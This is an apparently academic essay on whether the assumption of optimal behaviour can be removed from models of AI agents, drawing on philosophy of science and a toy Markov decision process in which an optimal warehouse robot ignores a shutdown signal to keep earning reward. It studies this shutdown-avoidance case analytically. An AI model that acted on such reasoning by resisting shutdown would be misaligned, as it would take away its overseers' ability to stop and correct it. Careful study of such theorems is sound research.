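# Galilean and ineliminable idealization: can the assumption of optimal behavior be removed from models of AI agents?

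## Two kinds of idealization and the optimal policy

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into a scientific theory. For example, physicists treat planes as frictionless and planets as points. Researchers who prove theorems about AI agents often assume that the agent is optimal, meaning that it collects as much reward as its environment allows. They don't expect a trained system to fit that description exactly.

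Philosophers of science disagree about the role of such assumptions. Ernan McMullin held that scientists typically introduce an idealization to make a problem tractable and can later remove it step by step. He called this kind Galilean. Robert Batterman holds that some idealizations are ineliminable, because certain phenomena can't be fully explained without them.

Suppose someone proves that in a certain environment every policy earning the maximum reward ignores a shutdown signal. An engineer trains a system in that environment for a few weeks and wants to know whether it will ignore the signal. The theorem does not strictly apply, because her system does not earn the maximum reward. But the law of fall in a vacuum is not strictly true of a stone dropped through air either, and it still gives the stone's speed over the first second to within a few percent. If the assumption of optimality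 works like the assumption of a vacuum, she can put the imperfections back and check how much of the conclusion still holds. She has to find out separately for each conclusion whether it does work that way.

### McMullin's account

In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), McMullin sorted idealizations by what the scientist simplifies. He was arguing partly against Nancy Cartwright's claim that explanation in physics has little to do with truth.

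In construct idealization, a scientist simplifies her model of the object. In what McMullin called formal idealization, she drops or distorts a feature she knows to be relevant, such as the slight flattening of an orbit that she draws as a circle. In material idealization, she leaves a feature unspecified because the present question does not depend on it, as physicists did when they treated the atomic nucleus as a small heavy ball and left its interior blank. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, a seminar handout on McMullin, explains that a formal idealization is repaired by correcting something already in the model, while a material one is repaired when later research fills in what was left unspecified.

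In causal idealization, a scientist simplifies the situation around the object. Galileo did this physically, by using smooth ramps to reduce friction, and in thought, by imagining a fall without air. McMullin credited him with the insight that one understands a complex set of causes by following each one separately and then combining them.

Air resistance gives a case simple enough to work through completely. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, considers a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. Gravity accelerates it at a rate g, and drag slows it in proportion to its speed v, with a friction coefficient k:

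dv/dt = g − kv, which gives v(t) = (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)).

Expanding the exponential as a power series turns this into

v(t) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

The first term is the law of fall in a vacuum. Every later term carries one more factor of k, so the series lists what the vacuum law leaves out, in the order in which one would put it back. With g = 9.8 metres per second squared and k = 0.1 per second, the speeds in metres per second are:

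| Time | With drag | Vacuum law, gt | Error of vacuum law | With one correction, gt − gkt²/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 0.975 | 0.98 | 0.5% | 0.975 |
| 1 s | 9.33 | 9.8 | 5% | 9.31 |
| 10 s | 61.9 | 98 | 58% | 49 |

The relative error depends only on the product kt and is roughly kt/2 while kt is small. Anyone who can tolerate a 5% error therefore knows in advance that they can use the vacuum law until about t = 0.1/k. The idealization is removable in a useful sense because it has a correction that also shows when the correction is unnecessary.

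But an assumption that is harmless for one conclusion can invalidate another. With drag, the body's speed levels off at g/k, here 98 metres per second, while in a vacuum it keeps increasing. After a minute, the speed is 97.8 metres per second with drag, but the vacuum law gives 588 metres per second. For any positive k, however small, the vacuum law is wrong about whether the body approaches a top speed.

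Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, argues that not even Galileo's pendulum is Galilean in McMullin's sense. A physicist could solve the pendulum's equation exactly if drag were proportional to speed, but drag on a real pendulum bob has a component that grows with the square of the speed. By Wayne's account, the equation with this component has no exact solution, and the usual method of adding corrections one power at a time breaks down over long periods because some of the terms grow without bound. Another expansion works, but physicists must first assume that the motion is nearly periodic. They take that assumption from watching pendulums, not from the equation, so Wayne concludes that the correction is ad hoc. He adds that with any drag, however weak, the long-run motion differs in kind from that of a frictionless pendulum.

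This last point proves too much, because it holds just as well for drag proportional to speed, which Wayne treats as correctable. A computer can also solve the quadratic equation step by step without assuming periodicity. The objection's warning about time still seems right, since a correction that works for ten swings may fail for ten thousand, as the drag table also shows.

### Bohr's atom as evidence

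McMullin thought that being able to remove an idealization did more than justify using the model for calculation. If a model itself suggests the corrections it needs, and those corrections work, he thought the model must have captured something of the real structure of its object. He drew his evidence from atomic physics.

In 1913 Niels Bohr modelled hydrogen as one electron orbiting a nucleus at rest, as if the nucleus were infinitely heavy. The electron obeyed Newton's mechanics but, contrary to classical electrodynamics, did not radiate while it stayed in orbit. Physicists knew that much of this was not literally true. Yet they could use the model to calculate the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines, and the result was close to the measured value.

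One repair to Bohr's model dropped the assumption that nuclei never move. Under that assumption, each line of ionized helium (one electron, twice hydrogen's nuclear charge) has exactly four times the frequency of the corresponding hydrogen line. If both nuclei have their actual masses, the factor is 4.0016. A correction of this kind removed most of the small remaining gap between Bohr's predictions for helium and the lines that the astrophysicist Alfred Fowler had measured.

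Arnold Sommerfeld made a second repair in 1916 by adding relativity to Bohr's model. The electron in hydrogen's lowest orbit moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light, so relativistic effects are small but not zero. Sommerfeld worked out relativistic elliptical orbits and derived the fine structure of hydrogen, a slight splitting of spectral lines that Bohr's original model left unexplained. His theory reduces to Bohr's when the electron is slow compared with light. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, take this as the model case of de-idealization, the replacement of an idealized assumption with a more realistic one to check what happens to the conclusion. Sommerfeld showed, by including relativity, that Bohr's results did not depend essentially on neglecting it.

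Schindler (2016), in *Theoretical Fertility McMullin-style*, objects that the history does not fit this account. Sommerfeld kept circular orbits as a special case rather than replacing them with ellipses, and even assumed that they were the most probable, to account for the brightness of the lines. Schindler also finds no remark by Bohr or Sommerfeld suggesting that they were removing a simplification. They wanted to fit the fine structure, which Michelson and Morley had observed in 1887. Bohr had allowed for elliptical orbits from the start, as Luo and Chua note, and used circles for convenience. McMullin had also argued that ordinary physics required the ellipses, which is an odd argument because the model's electrons already violate the laws of ordinary physics.

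Part of this is irrelevant to how the engineer would use the example. At low speed, the corrected formula reduces algebraically to Bohr's energies, whatever Sommerfeld's reasons for changing the model. Schindler's complaint about helium also seems beside the point here. He doubts that applying the model to a new element is a de-idealization, which is fair, but giving the nucleus a finite mass plainly is one.

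The objection seriously weakens McMullin's larger claim. Schindler quotes the historian Helge Kragh, who wrote that Sommerfeld reached the correct formula from "an utterly inadequate model". Electrons do not travel in orbits of this kind. So a correction can fit naturally into a model, and even yield good predictions, while something more basic in the model is wrong. De-idealizing one assumption resolves doubts about that assumption only. A researcher who shows that a theorem about AI agents holds without perfect optimality must still show that the theorem's states and rewards describe the system she trained.

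Luo and Chua therefore accept a modest version of McMullin's view, in which a partial correction already justifies a model within some range, even if the corrected model still contains other idealizations. Sommerfeld's model, for example, still treated the proton as structureless. This version fits McMullin's own description of de-idealization as "gradually adding back the complexities". Critics often take de-idealization to mean a return to the complete truth about the object, which nobody has for a hydrogen atom.

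### Batterman's breaking drop

In *Idealization and modeling*, Batterman (2008) rejects the assumption that adding detail always improves an explanation. His main example is a drop of water breaking away from a tap.

Physicists usually treat the water as a continuous fluid with no molecules and describe it with the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. Let h(z, t) be the radius of the neck of water at height z and time t. Surface tension squeezes the neck. As the neck thins, its surface curves more sharply, which raises the pressure inside and drives the fluid out faster, thinning the neck further. After a finite time the equations reach a singularity, where the radius falls to zero and the curvature of the surface and the speed of the fluid go to infinity.

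Close to that moment the problem becomes simpler. The fluid's acceleration is so great that gravity no longer matters. The neck is so small compared with the nozzle that the nozzle's width no longer matters either. What remains is the fluid's density ρ, its viscosity ν (kinematic viscosity, strictly) and its surface tension σ, and these combine into one natural length and one natural time:

ℓ = ρν²/σ and τ = ρ²ν³/σ².

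If the viscosity doubles, the breakup looks the same at lengths four times as large and over durations eight times as long. On handbook values, ℓ is about 14 nanometres for water and between two and three centimetres for glycerol, so lengths can be rescaled by a factor of more than a million between two ordinary liquids.

Now measure distance and time from the point of breakup in these units, as z′ and t′. The physicist Jens Eggers showed that near the singularity the neck has the form

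h = |t′|^a × Φ(z′/|t′|^b),

where dimensional analysis fixes the exponents a and b. This is a scaling solution. It means that the profile of the neck at one moment is a stretched copy of its profile at any other, and Φ is the outline that they all share. The initial conditions and the nozzle have dropped out of the formula, and the liquid's own properties enter only through the units. So different liquids from different nozzles should break with the same outline, and over a wide range they do. Water in air shows a narrow cone that meets a nearly spherical drop, whether it dripped from a tap or flew off a breaking wave. Physicists call this sort of agreement among systems that differ in detail universality.

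Batterman reports limits to the universality of the drop's shape at breakup. The shape depends on how the fluid's viscosity compares with that of its surroundings, so water breaking up in air has a different shape from a liquid breaking up in another of similar viscosity. When the drop is much less viscous than the fluid around it, there is no universal shape, and the shape near breakup still depends on the starting conditions. Another group of physicists has argued that random disturbances change the shape near breakup and that Eggers's solution needs correcting for them.

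Batterman discusses a molecule-by-molecule simulation in which Moseler and Landman followed about 200,000 propane molecules through a gold nozzle six nanometres wide. The jets broke up after about 170 nanometres on average. No two runs were alike, but the neck of the jet most often looked like two cones joined at their tips. The ordinary continuum equations, which leave molecules out, wrongly predicted a long thin neck. When Moseler and Landman added random noise to those equations to represent molecular fluctuations, the double cone appeared.

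Batterman asks why the double cone is typical. Repeated simulations show that it is, but this is a statistical generalization and does not explain why. Explaining it in the way that worked for the tap would require a singularity that separates the breakup from everything else, and Newton's equations for the molecules never produce one in a finite time. Even in the simulated images, the breakup has no exact place or instant. Eggers later derived the double cone, but from the noisy continuum equations and on the assumption that a singularity occurs at a fixed time. Batterman therefore concludes that the idealized theory explains something that the detailed one cannot. He calls a model that keeps only what is needed to account for a regularity a minimal model, and he regards attempts to improve it with more detail as self-defeating.

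Batterman's argument is strongest when he keeps to a narrow claim. He accepts that the simulations get the shape right, but denies that they explain why so many different cases share it. This won't persuade a reader who thinks that a full causal history of each drop is explanation enough. Norton objects on other grounds, holding in general that explanations built on limits can use the values that properties approach without any idealized infinite system. The nanojet case also complicates the argument. The first continuum theory failed at that scale, and Moseler and Landman fixed it by adding back a complexity, noise, which is clearly a Galilean step. The same equations therefore contain one idealization that can be removed, the smoothness of the flow, and another that perhaps cannot, the singularity.

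Even if Batterman is right, a conclusion that relies on an ineliminable idealization can still be true of real things. Real drops do have the shape, and only the explanation of why they have it depends on the idealization. The engineer can therefore ask separately whether her imperfect system will behave as the theorem describes and, if it does, whether the theorem's reasoning explains why.

Biologists have argued about a similar assumption for some time, since many of their models treat a trait as the best available solution to a problem posed by natural selection. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Elgin and Sober defend such models on the ground that replacing the false assumptions with true ones would barely change the predictions. This is McMullin's test applied to an optimum. Applying it to AI agents requires an exact definition of "optimal".

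### The optimal policy in a small model

The standard model is a Markov decision process. In each state s of the environment, the agent takes an action a, receives a numerical reward R(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of discounted rewards if the agent starts there and follows the policy.

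An optimal policy has the highest value attainable in the model. With finitely many states and actions there is always at least one policy that is best from every state at once. Its values V\* satisfy the Bellman equation,

V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ],

with the sum running over next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, on the assumption that the agent goes on acting optimally from there.

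Suppose a warehouse robot has three states, Signal, Working and Off, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. The robot starts in Signal, where a shutdown signal has just sounded. If it complies, it gets a reward of 5 and moves to Off. If it ignores the signal, it gets no reward and moves to Working. In Working, it can continue, which gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in Working, or stop, which gives no reward and moves it to Off. Off is permanent and gives no reward.

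We can solve this by working backwards. Off is worth 0. In Working, stopping is worth 0 and carrying on forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so V\*(Working) = 10. In Signal, complying is worth 5 and ignoring the signal is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal policy is therefore to ignore the signal and then work forever, which is worth 4 more than the best policy that complies.

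This is a simple case of the engineer's theorem, and even here the conclusion depends on γ as well as on optimality. Ignoring the signal is worth γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5 only if γ is greater than 5/6. With γ = 0.5, ignoring the signal is worth 1, so an optimal robot complies.

Anyone can find the optimal policy for three states by hand, but real systems face far more. If each possible text counts as a state and the vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 texts of just 20 fragments. Training covers a tiny fraction of them, and the system's behavior in the rest depends on how it generalizes. Training also improves the policy through small local adjustments and stops when time or money runs out, with no guarantee that the result is the best possible policy or even the best that the same network could represent. Habits that earned reward on the training examples can persist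 where they earn none. Developers also often have the finished system choose partly at random, so it sometimes takes an action other than its top-rated one.

Small faults of this sort can matter even when they occur far from the decision. Suppose the trained robot's only flaw is that at each step in Working it stops by mistake with probability 0.1. Working is then worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, and ignoring the signal is worth about 4.3. Complying is worth 5, so it is now the better choice. If the probability of stopping by mistake is only 0.05, ignoring the signal is worth about 5.9 and is still the better choice. The two choices are equally good when that probability is about 0.074.

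## Deciding what would count as removing an idealization

A supporter of the shutdown theorem could cite the warehouse robot that stops by mistake 5% of the time as proof that optimality doesn't matter, and a critic could cite the robot that stops by mistake 10% of the time as proof that it does. Both would be choosing their test after seeing the result, so the engineer needs a standard she can write down beforehand.

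### The demand for a complete representation

Weisberg reads Galilean idealization as a promise to eventually represent the object completely and without distortion. Luo and Chua, who quote him, reply that by this standard nobody was entitled to use Bohr's model in the 1920s. Physicists still have no theory they expect to hold at every scale.

The engineer can store every number in her trained network on a disk, but this gives her less of an advantage than it might seem. The numbers describe the network, not the warehouse, and in practice she can't work out from them what the network will do in every situation.

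John Earman, a philosopher of physics, proposed a narrower test in 2004, which Luo and Chua also quote. Under his test, an effect is not genuine if it disappears when one removes the idealizations. For example, a falling stone's unlimited gain in speed is not a genuine effect, because it disappears with any drag. The stone's speed over the first second, however, stays close to its speed in a vacuum even when drag is included.

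Earman's principle has the advantage of applying to one effect at a time, but it is harder to use for optimality than for drag. A physicist who removes the assumption of a vacuum replaces it with air, whereas someone who removes optimality could replace it with any of countless imperfect policies. The robot's reason to ignore the signal disappears under some of these policies but not others, so we can apply the principle only after specifying what replaces the optimal policy.

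### Why an assumption may not come out cleanly

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that philosophers have wrongly treated de-idealization as the reversal of idealization. They take most of their examples from economics and describe four tasks that a modeler may face: recomposing, reformulating, concretizing and situating.

Recomposing means putting back causes that the modeler had treated as absent, too small to matter, or constant. The restored causes may depend on one another and on what is already in the model. As a small example, the robot's mistakes in Working change its best choice in Signal. Several causes that are negligible individually may also matter together.

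Reformulating is necessary when the mathematics itself relies on the assumption. An economist may believe that markets only tend toward equilibrium, but if her data are aggregates collected at long intervals, she has to write her equations as if every market were in equilibrium at once. The Bellman equation causes similar trouble, because its "max" is not a number that anyone can turn down. For a policy π that takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the corresponding equation is

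V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) × [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Someone who solves the Bellman equation gets the optimal policy out of it. To use this equation she has to put a policy in, so she must already know how the agent errs.

Concretizing means giving an abstract concept definite content. Knuuttila and Morgan's example is "economic man", who resembles the optimal agent. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight gave him perfect knowledge and foresight. Taking away some of that knowledge could leave him facing either risk, to which one can attach probabilities, or uncertainty, about which one knows nothing, a distinction Knight himself drew. Knight later remarked that his perfectly informed man was a slot machine, with no intelligence. A realistic version would therefore need a capacity for reasoning that the original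 never had, which Knuuttila and Morgan call a problem for artificial intelligence. The engineer already has a system that chooses under uncertainty, but she lacks a definition of "imperfect" that fits it.

Situating means fitting a model to a particular place or use. Economists drew different versions of the supply-and-demand diagram for racehorses, which few people trade, and for fish, which spoil. Field experiments on poverty that work at one site often fail at another. Similarly, a realistic account of a warehouse robot's mistakes may be of little use for understanding a chatbot's.

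Knuuttila and Morgan also point out that scientists often start from a simple model and never had a detailed one to simplify. Mathematicians were studying Markov decision processes decades before anyone trained today's networks, so the engineer has no list of deleted details to restore.

Collin Rice goes further in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. He denies that most explanatory models can be divided, as many philosophers divide them, into an accurate part that explains and a false part that does no harm. One of his examples is the lattice gas, in which point particles move along a hexagonal grid in six possible directions. When particles meet at a node and their momentum sums to zero, they turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid is made of such particles, but with many particles and many steps the model reproduces much of the large-scale behavior of real fluids. Rice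 calls this a holistic distortion, meaning that the model misrepresents the fluid throughout and has no separate false part to correct.

Optimality could be part of a distortion of this kind. A policy is optimal only relative to a set of states, rewards and probabilities, and all of these may be unrealistic together. But Rice's argument is about correcting a model piece by piece. A physicist who can't correct the lattice gas that way can still compare its results with those of a different model or with a real fluid.

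### Luo and Chua's weaker standard

Luo and Chua accept much of this criticism and propose a weaker standard for de-idealization. On their account, someone de-idealizes a model by showing that it is close to something she has reason to think is more realistic, which may be another idealized model or a body of measurements.

How close a model must be to the real system depends on its purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for studying facial expressions. Physicists often replace sin θ with θ, which is wrong by about 0.005% at one degree and by nearly 5% at 30 degrees. The modeler decides how much error is acceptable, but whether the model stays within that limit is a matter of fact. Even after removing the idealization, she may keep using the idealized model if it is easier to work with or explains better.

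Luo and Chua describe three procedures. Intra-model de-idealization stays within one family of models and varies a parameter. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as having no size and no attraction for one another. Van der Waals's equation includes both:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

where a measures the attraction and b the volume that the molecules take up. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal law. On handbook values for one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the ideal law overstates the pressure by about 0.4% in a 25-litre container and by about 11% in a one-litre container. This is the same sort of result as the drag series gave, an error with a known size and a known range. But the procedure needs a parameter to vary, and the models have to converge as it varies. Physicists can shrink the cosmological constant, which curves empty space, toward zero, but the energy then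 jumps at zero instead of settling toward its value in flat space.

In inter-model de-idealization, researchers look for the same feature in a more realistic family of models that is built differently. The first exact models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities form without it, using a different argument rather than gradually relaxing the symmetry. They defined a singularity differently, as a path that ends after a finite length, and assumed that a "trapped surface" exists. Demetrios Christodoulou then showed that such surfaces form under generic conditions.

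Luo and Chua also allow comparisons between domains, such as an argument that gravitational waves carry energy because they resemble electromagnetic waves in the relevant ways. This seems to be the weakest form of the procedure, because two domains may share formulas by coincidence, so someone has to show that the physical resemblance is real.

In measurement de-idealization, scientists compare a model's predictions with observations as they refine the model. One good prediction is weak evidence. Luo and Chua want the remaining errors to shrink across many settings, and the pattern of errors to show which refinements help. For example, a first calculation from Newton's law gave only about half the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit, and Alexis Clairaut recovered the rest by carrying the calculation one order further. Bohr's model eventually failed this kind of test because physicists could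 not remove its discrepancies by any refinement.

One of Luo and Chua's examples shows why a single comparison is weak evidence. In the 1960s physicists measured δ, a number that describes how a gas's pressure varies with its volume at the critical temperature, and found about 4.2. Older theories gave 3, while the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists also apply to gases, gave 5.2. The Ising model was only slightly closer, with an error of 1.0 against 1.2. The better evidence for it is that its agreement with the experiments improved as physicists refined both.

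McMullin distrusted corrections that merely fit the data. Luo and Chua answer that a model rarely keeps fitting over many refinements and many kinds of experiment unless something in the world constrains it. They also concede that a stricter philosopher may not count measurement and comparisons across domains as "de-idealization". The name matters less to an engineer than which cases each method covers. A proof about a class of policies holds for every policy in the class, while measurements support conclusions only about cases that resemble those measured.

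### Limit properties and limit systems

The intra-model procedure relies on limits, which can be misleading. Norton uses "approximation" for an inexact description of the object itself and "idealization" for a second system, real or imagined, whose properties describe the object inexactly. The formula gt is an approximation of a falling stone's speed in air. An imagined stone falling in a vacuum, whose speed the formula gives exactly, is an idealization. We can always drop the imagined system and keep the formula, but we can't always find a system that fits a given formula.

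Norton shows this with three solids. Each starts as a sphere of radius 1 and grows without end, and he tracks the ratio of its surface area to its volume.

The capsule is the sphere cut in half, with a cylinder of length a between the halves. Its area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 2 as a grows. An infinite cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2.

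The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches 0 as the radius r increases. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of 0, because all the points of a sphere lie at the same finite distance from its center, and no two points are infinitely far apart.

The ellipsoid is the sphere stretched in one direction to a half-length a. Its volume is 4πa/3 and its area approaches π²a as a grows, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.356. But the limiting shape is again the infinite cylinder, which has a ratio of 2. The two ratios differ because the ellipsoid, unlike the cylinder, tapers along its whole length, however long it is.

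| Size (a or r) | Capsule | Growing sphere | Ellipsoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.571 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.118 | 0.3 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.013 | 0.03 | 2.356 |
| Value approached (limit property) | 2 | 0 | 2.356 |
| Value for the shape at the end (limit system) | 2 | no such shape | 2 |

Whether the robot behaves like the capsule or the ellipsoid depends on the question. In a series of robots whose probability ε of stopping by mistake shrinks toward zero, the optimal robot is the limit system. Ignoring the signal is worth 3.17 more than complying when ε is 0.01, 3.91 more when ε is 0.001, and 4 more for the optimal robot, so the limit property and the limit system match in this case.

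Once it has started working, a robot with any ε above zero eventually switches itself off with probability 1. This takes 1,000 steps on average if ε is 0.001. The optimal robot never switches itself off, so on this question it is a bad guide to every other robot in the series, however small their ε. It becomes a good guide to robots with small ε if the question includes a deadline. The probability that a robot is still working after 100 steps is about 0.90 when ε is 0.001, and it approaches 1, the optimal robot's value, as ε shrinks.

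### Whether infinite limits are dispensable

Batterman's examples include the breaking drop and phase transitions such as boiling. Physicists calculate the properties of a boiling liquid from its partition function, a weighted sum over all the states the liquid can be in. For a finite number of particles, these properties vary smoothly with temperature, and a true jump appears only in the limit of infinitely many particles. The physicist Leo Kadanoff concluded that no finite system has a phase transition, even though the water in a boiling kettle has a finite number of particles.

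Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, describe the resulting dispute as one between essentialists, who think science can't account for some phenomena without such idealizations, and dispensabilists, who think it can. They also list perfectly rational agents as an ordinary example of idealization, but the dispute is about infinite systems.

Norton, a dispensabilist, argues that physicists need the jump only as a limit property. He illustrates this with a toy energy curve, (x/L)^(2n), which is smooth for every finite n. At n = 100, its value is below a billionth at x = 0.9L and about 190 million at x = 1.1L, so a box with vertical walls describes the curve very well. Physicists can use that description without supposing that a particle with infinite n exists.

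Norton makes the same point about renormalization, the method by which physicists explain why different substances behave alike near a critical point. They group neighboring particles into blocks, treat each block as a new particle, and repeat. At each step the old and new descriptions must have the same partition function. For infinitely many particles that function is zero or infinite, so the requirement is uninformative. He concludes that the calculations concern finite systems of increasing size, and that Batterman's supposed infinite idealizations are only approximations.

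Using an infinite system can also introduce errors. Norton shows that an infinite chain of masses joined by springs, unlike any finite chain, can start moving from rest with no cause, which violates the conservation of energy. He therefore argues that an infinite system adds nothing if it agrees with the limit properties, and that physicists should discard it if it doesn't.

According to Norton, Jeremy Butterfield holds that there is "emergence before the limit", meaning that large finite systems already show the new behavior to a very good approximation. Butterfield also thinks behavior can be new and robust at a large scale even if physicists can derive it from the small scale.

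In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens looks for a position between Norton's and Batterman's. Biologists often say that an infinite population has no genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. If each of n animals independently has a 60% chance of carrying a gene, the share that carries it typically strays from 60% by about 15 percentage points when n is 10 and by 1.5 points when n is 1,000. But biologists can't simply set n to infinity. With infinitely many carriers and infinitely many non-carriers, you can match them one to one or two to one, so there is no fact about what share are carriers.

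Norton would treat the drift-free model as a calculating device. Strevens thinks it is more than that, because biologists use it to explain real changes. He proposes that they write a model for each finite population that uses only shares, not numbers, take the limit of those models, and by convention call the result a model of an infinite population. The convention is useful because it lets biologists signal that drift is irrelevant to what they are explaining. He reads perfect rationality in economics the same way, as a claim that people's lapses from it make no difference to the phenomenon being explained.

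On this reading, one can test the optimality assumption by checking whether mistakes are irrelevant to a given conclusion. Mistakes are irrelevant to the conclusion that the robot should ignore the signal if they are rare enough, but at every ε above zero they matter to the conclusion that it never switches off.

Batterman's side can answer Norton by appealing to renormalization, which Rice presents as a way to find out which details of a substance are irrelevant to its large-scale behavior. Rice holds that physicists must take the infinite limit before they can apply it. Batterman, whom Rice quotes, adds that a finite number of particles can't produce the mathematical break that represents the difference between, for example, a liquid and a gas. Norton replies that there is no true break in a kettle, only a change too quick to distinguish from one. He says that establishing a true break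 would refute the theory that matter consists of atoms.

The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ over what needs explaining. Norton wants to explain the very rapid change, for which the limit property is enough, while Batterman wants to explain a difference in kind, which finite systems show only approximately. Baron offers a partial settlement, which Fletcher and colleagues summarize. Scientists may need an idealization now and still have good reason to expect to do without it eventually, because it conflicts with something else they know, such as the existence of atoms.

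Norton seems to be right about what systems do, and Luo and Chua also think that recent work has largely answered Batterman's worry. It is less clear whether a limit property explains as much as Batterman wants. The engineer can leave that open when predicting what her system will do, because she needs only the limit property and an estimate of how far her system is from the limit.

### A procedure for the engineer

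She can now set her standard in four steps, before running any test.

1. She names the conclusion. "The robot should ignore the signal", "ignoring the signal is worth 4 more than complying" and "a working robot never switches off" all follow from the same optimal policy, and each needs its own test.

2. She names a more realistic class of agents and gives her reason for thinking it more realistic. If her logs show a robot stopping by mistake on about 3% of steps, she might choose all robots with ε between 0 and 0.05. "Imperfect robots" would be too vague, since that includes robots that act at random.

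3. She says how close is close enough. For a yes-or-no conclusion, she can require the same answer throughout the class. For a number, she needs a tolerance. If she wants the advantage of 4 to be right within 10%, ε must stay below about 0.0046, whereas the advice to ignore the signal holds up to about 0.074. If the conclusion fails in her chosen class, she records the failure and does not shrink the class to exclude it.

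4. She chooses a kind of de-idealization. If the class has a parameter that leads back to the optimal policy, as ε does, she can vary it and check that the limit property and the limit system agree. If her agents choose by a different rule altogether, she can try to derive the conclusion from that rule, as Penrose and Hawking derived singularities without symmetry. If she has no usable model of how her system chooses, she has to measure its behavior in many settings and over several versions, and look for a pattern in the errors.

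## Finding what the optimality assumption does in an argument

Before the engineer can replace the assumption of optimality, she has to know which part of it her theorem uses. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with the sentence "Autonomous agents optimize the reward function we give them." That sentence makes two claims, one about which reward the agent pursues and one about how well the agent pursues it. A proof about an optimal policy usually assumes more than these two claims.

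### The component claims

Calling a robot optimal involves five claims: its choices follow this particular reward function, it always takes the option with the highest value, it does so in every state (including states unlike those in training), its model of the environment is accurate, and its computation takes no time or resources. A trained robot can fail to satisfy any one of these and still satisfy the rest. In the warehouse example, complying with the signal is worth 5 and ignoring it is worth 9.

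Suppose training leaves the robot with a slightly different goal, under which complying is worth 10. The robot plans perfectly toward that goal and complies. But any robot is optimal for some reward function, because every policy is optimal for a function that gives every outcome the same reward. Saying that the robot is optimal for a different goal therefore has content only if we specify the reward function in advance.

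A robot may also rate both options correctly but not always take the better one. If the robot takes its top-rated option in Signal only 80% of the time, it complies the other 20%.

Next, suppose every training run starts in Working and the signal never sounds. A robot that keeps working earns 10, the maximum, whatever it would do in Signal. Its perfect training reward therefore doesn't constrain how it would respond to a signal.

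The robot could instead plan perfectly with a wrong model of the warehouse. If its model includes a 20% chance, after each step of work, of a breakdown that moves it to Off, then working is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6, and ignoring the signal is worth about 3.2, so the robot complies. Theorists often drop the assumption of a known environment and keep the others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns a probability to every computable environment and chooses actions with high expected reward given that uncertainty. AIXI may explore, because information can bring reward later.

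Finally, a robot with limited computing time might look only a few steps ahead. If it counts only the first n steps of work, it values ignoring the signal at 9 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). This is 4.7 for n = 7 and 5.1 for n = 8, so the robot complies if it looks seven working steps ahead but not if it looks eight ahead.

More computing time fixes the short lookahead, but if the robot has a different goal, the extra time only makes it better at pursuing that goal.

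### Substituting an arbitrary rule

To find out which of these claims a proof needs, the engineer can mark every line that uses optimality, replace the maximum with an arbitrary choice rule, and see which line fails first. The proof that the robot ignores the signal has four lines:

1. Off is worth 0.
2. The robot continues forever in Working, so Working is worth 10.
3. Ignoring the signal is therefore worth 9, which is more than the 5 for complying.
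4. The robot takes the option that is worth more, so it ignores the signal.

Lines 2 and 4 use optimality. If the robot instead continues in Working with some probability c and ignores the signal with some probability q, line 2 fails as written, because Working is now worth c/(1 − 0.9c). Line 3 still holds as long as c is above about 0.926 (which corresponds to the earlier 0.074 threshold for mistakes), because it depends only on the ordering of the two options. Line 4 fails completely. The values of the two options don't determine q, so the engineer needs a new premise to connect values with choices. If she can show that the robot takes the better option more often than not, she can conclude that it usually ignores the signal.

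One result needs no premise about the robot. A policy that ignores the signal and then works forever earns 4 more than any policy that complies. The proof still contains a maximum, because it compares the best policies of two kinds, but that maximum depends on the reward and the environment, not on how any agent behaves. The engineer should therefore check whether each "max" in a proof describes the agent or only the problem.

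The substitution also makes it easier to see what sort of conclusion she has.

| Kind of conclusion | Example | What supports it without optimality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal | Every robot in this class ignores the signal | A proof that covers the whole class; one compliant robot refutes it |
| Tendency | Robots trained this way usually ignore the signal | Measurements, or a probability distribution over robots |
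| Existence | Some robot that earns at least 8 ignores the signal | A single example, which can be the optimal robot |
| What the objective favors | Ignoring the signal earns 4 more than complying | The reward and the environment alone |

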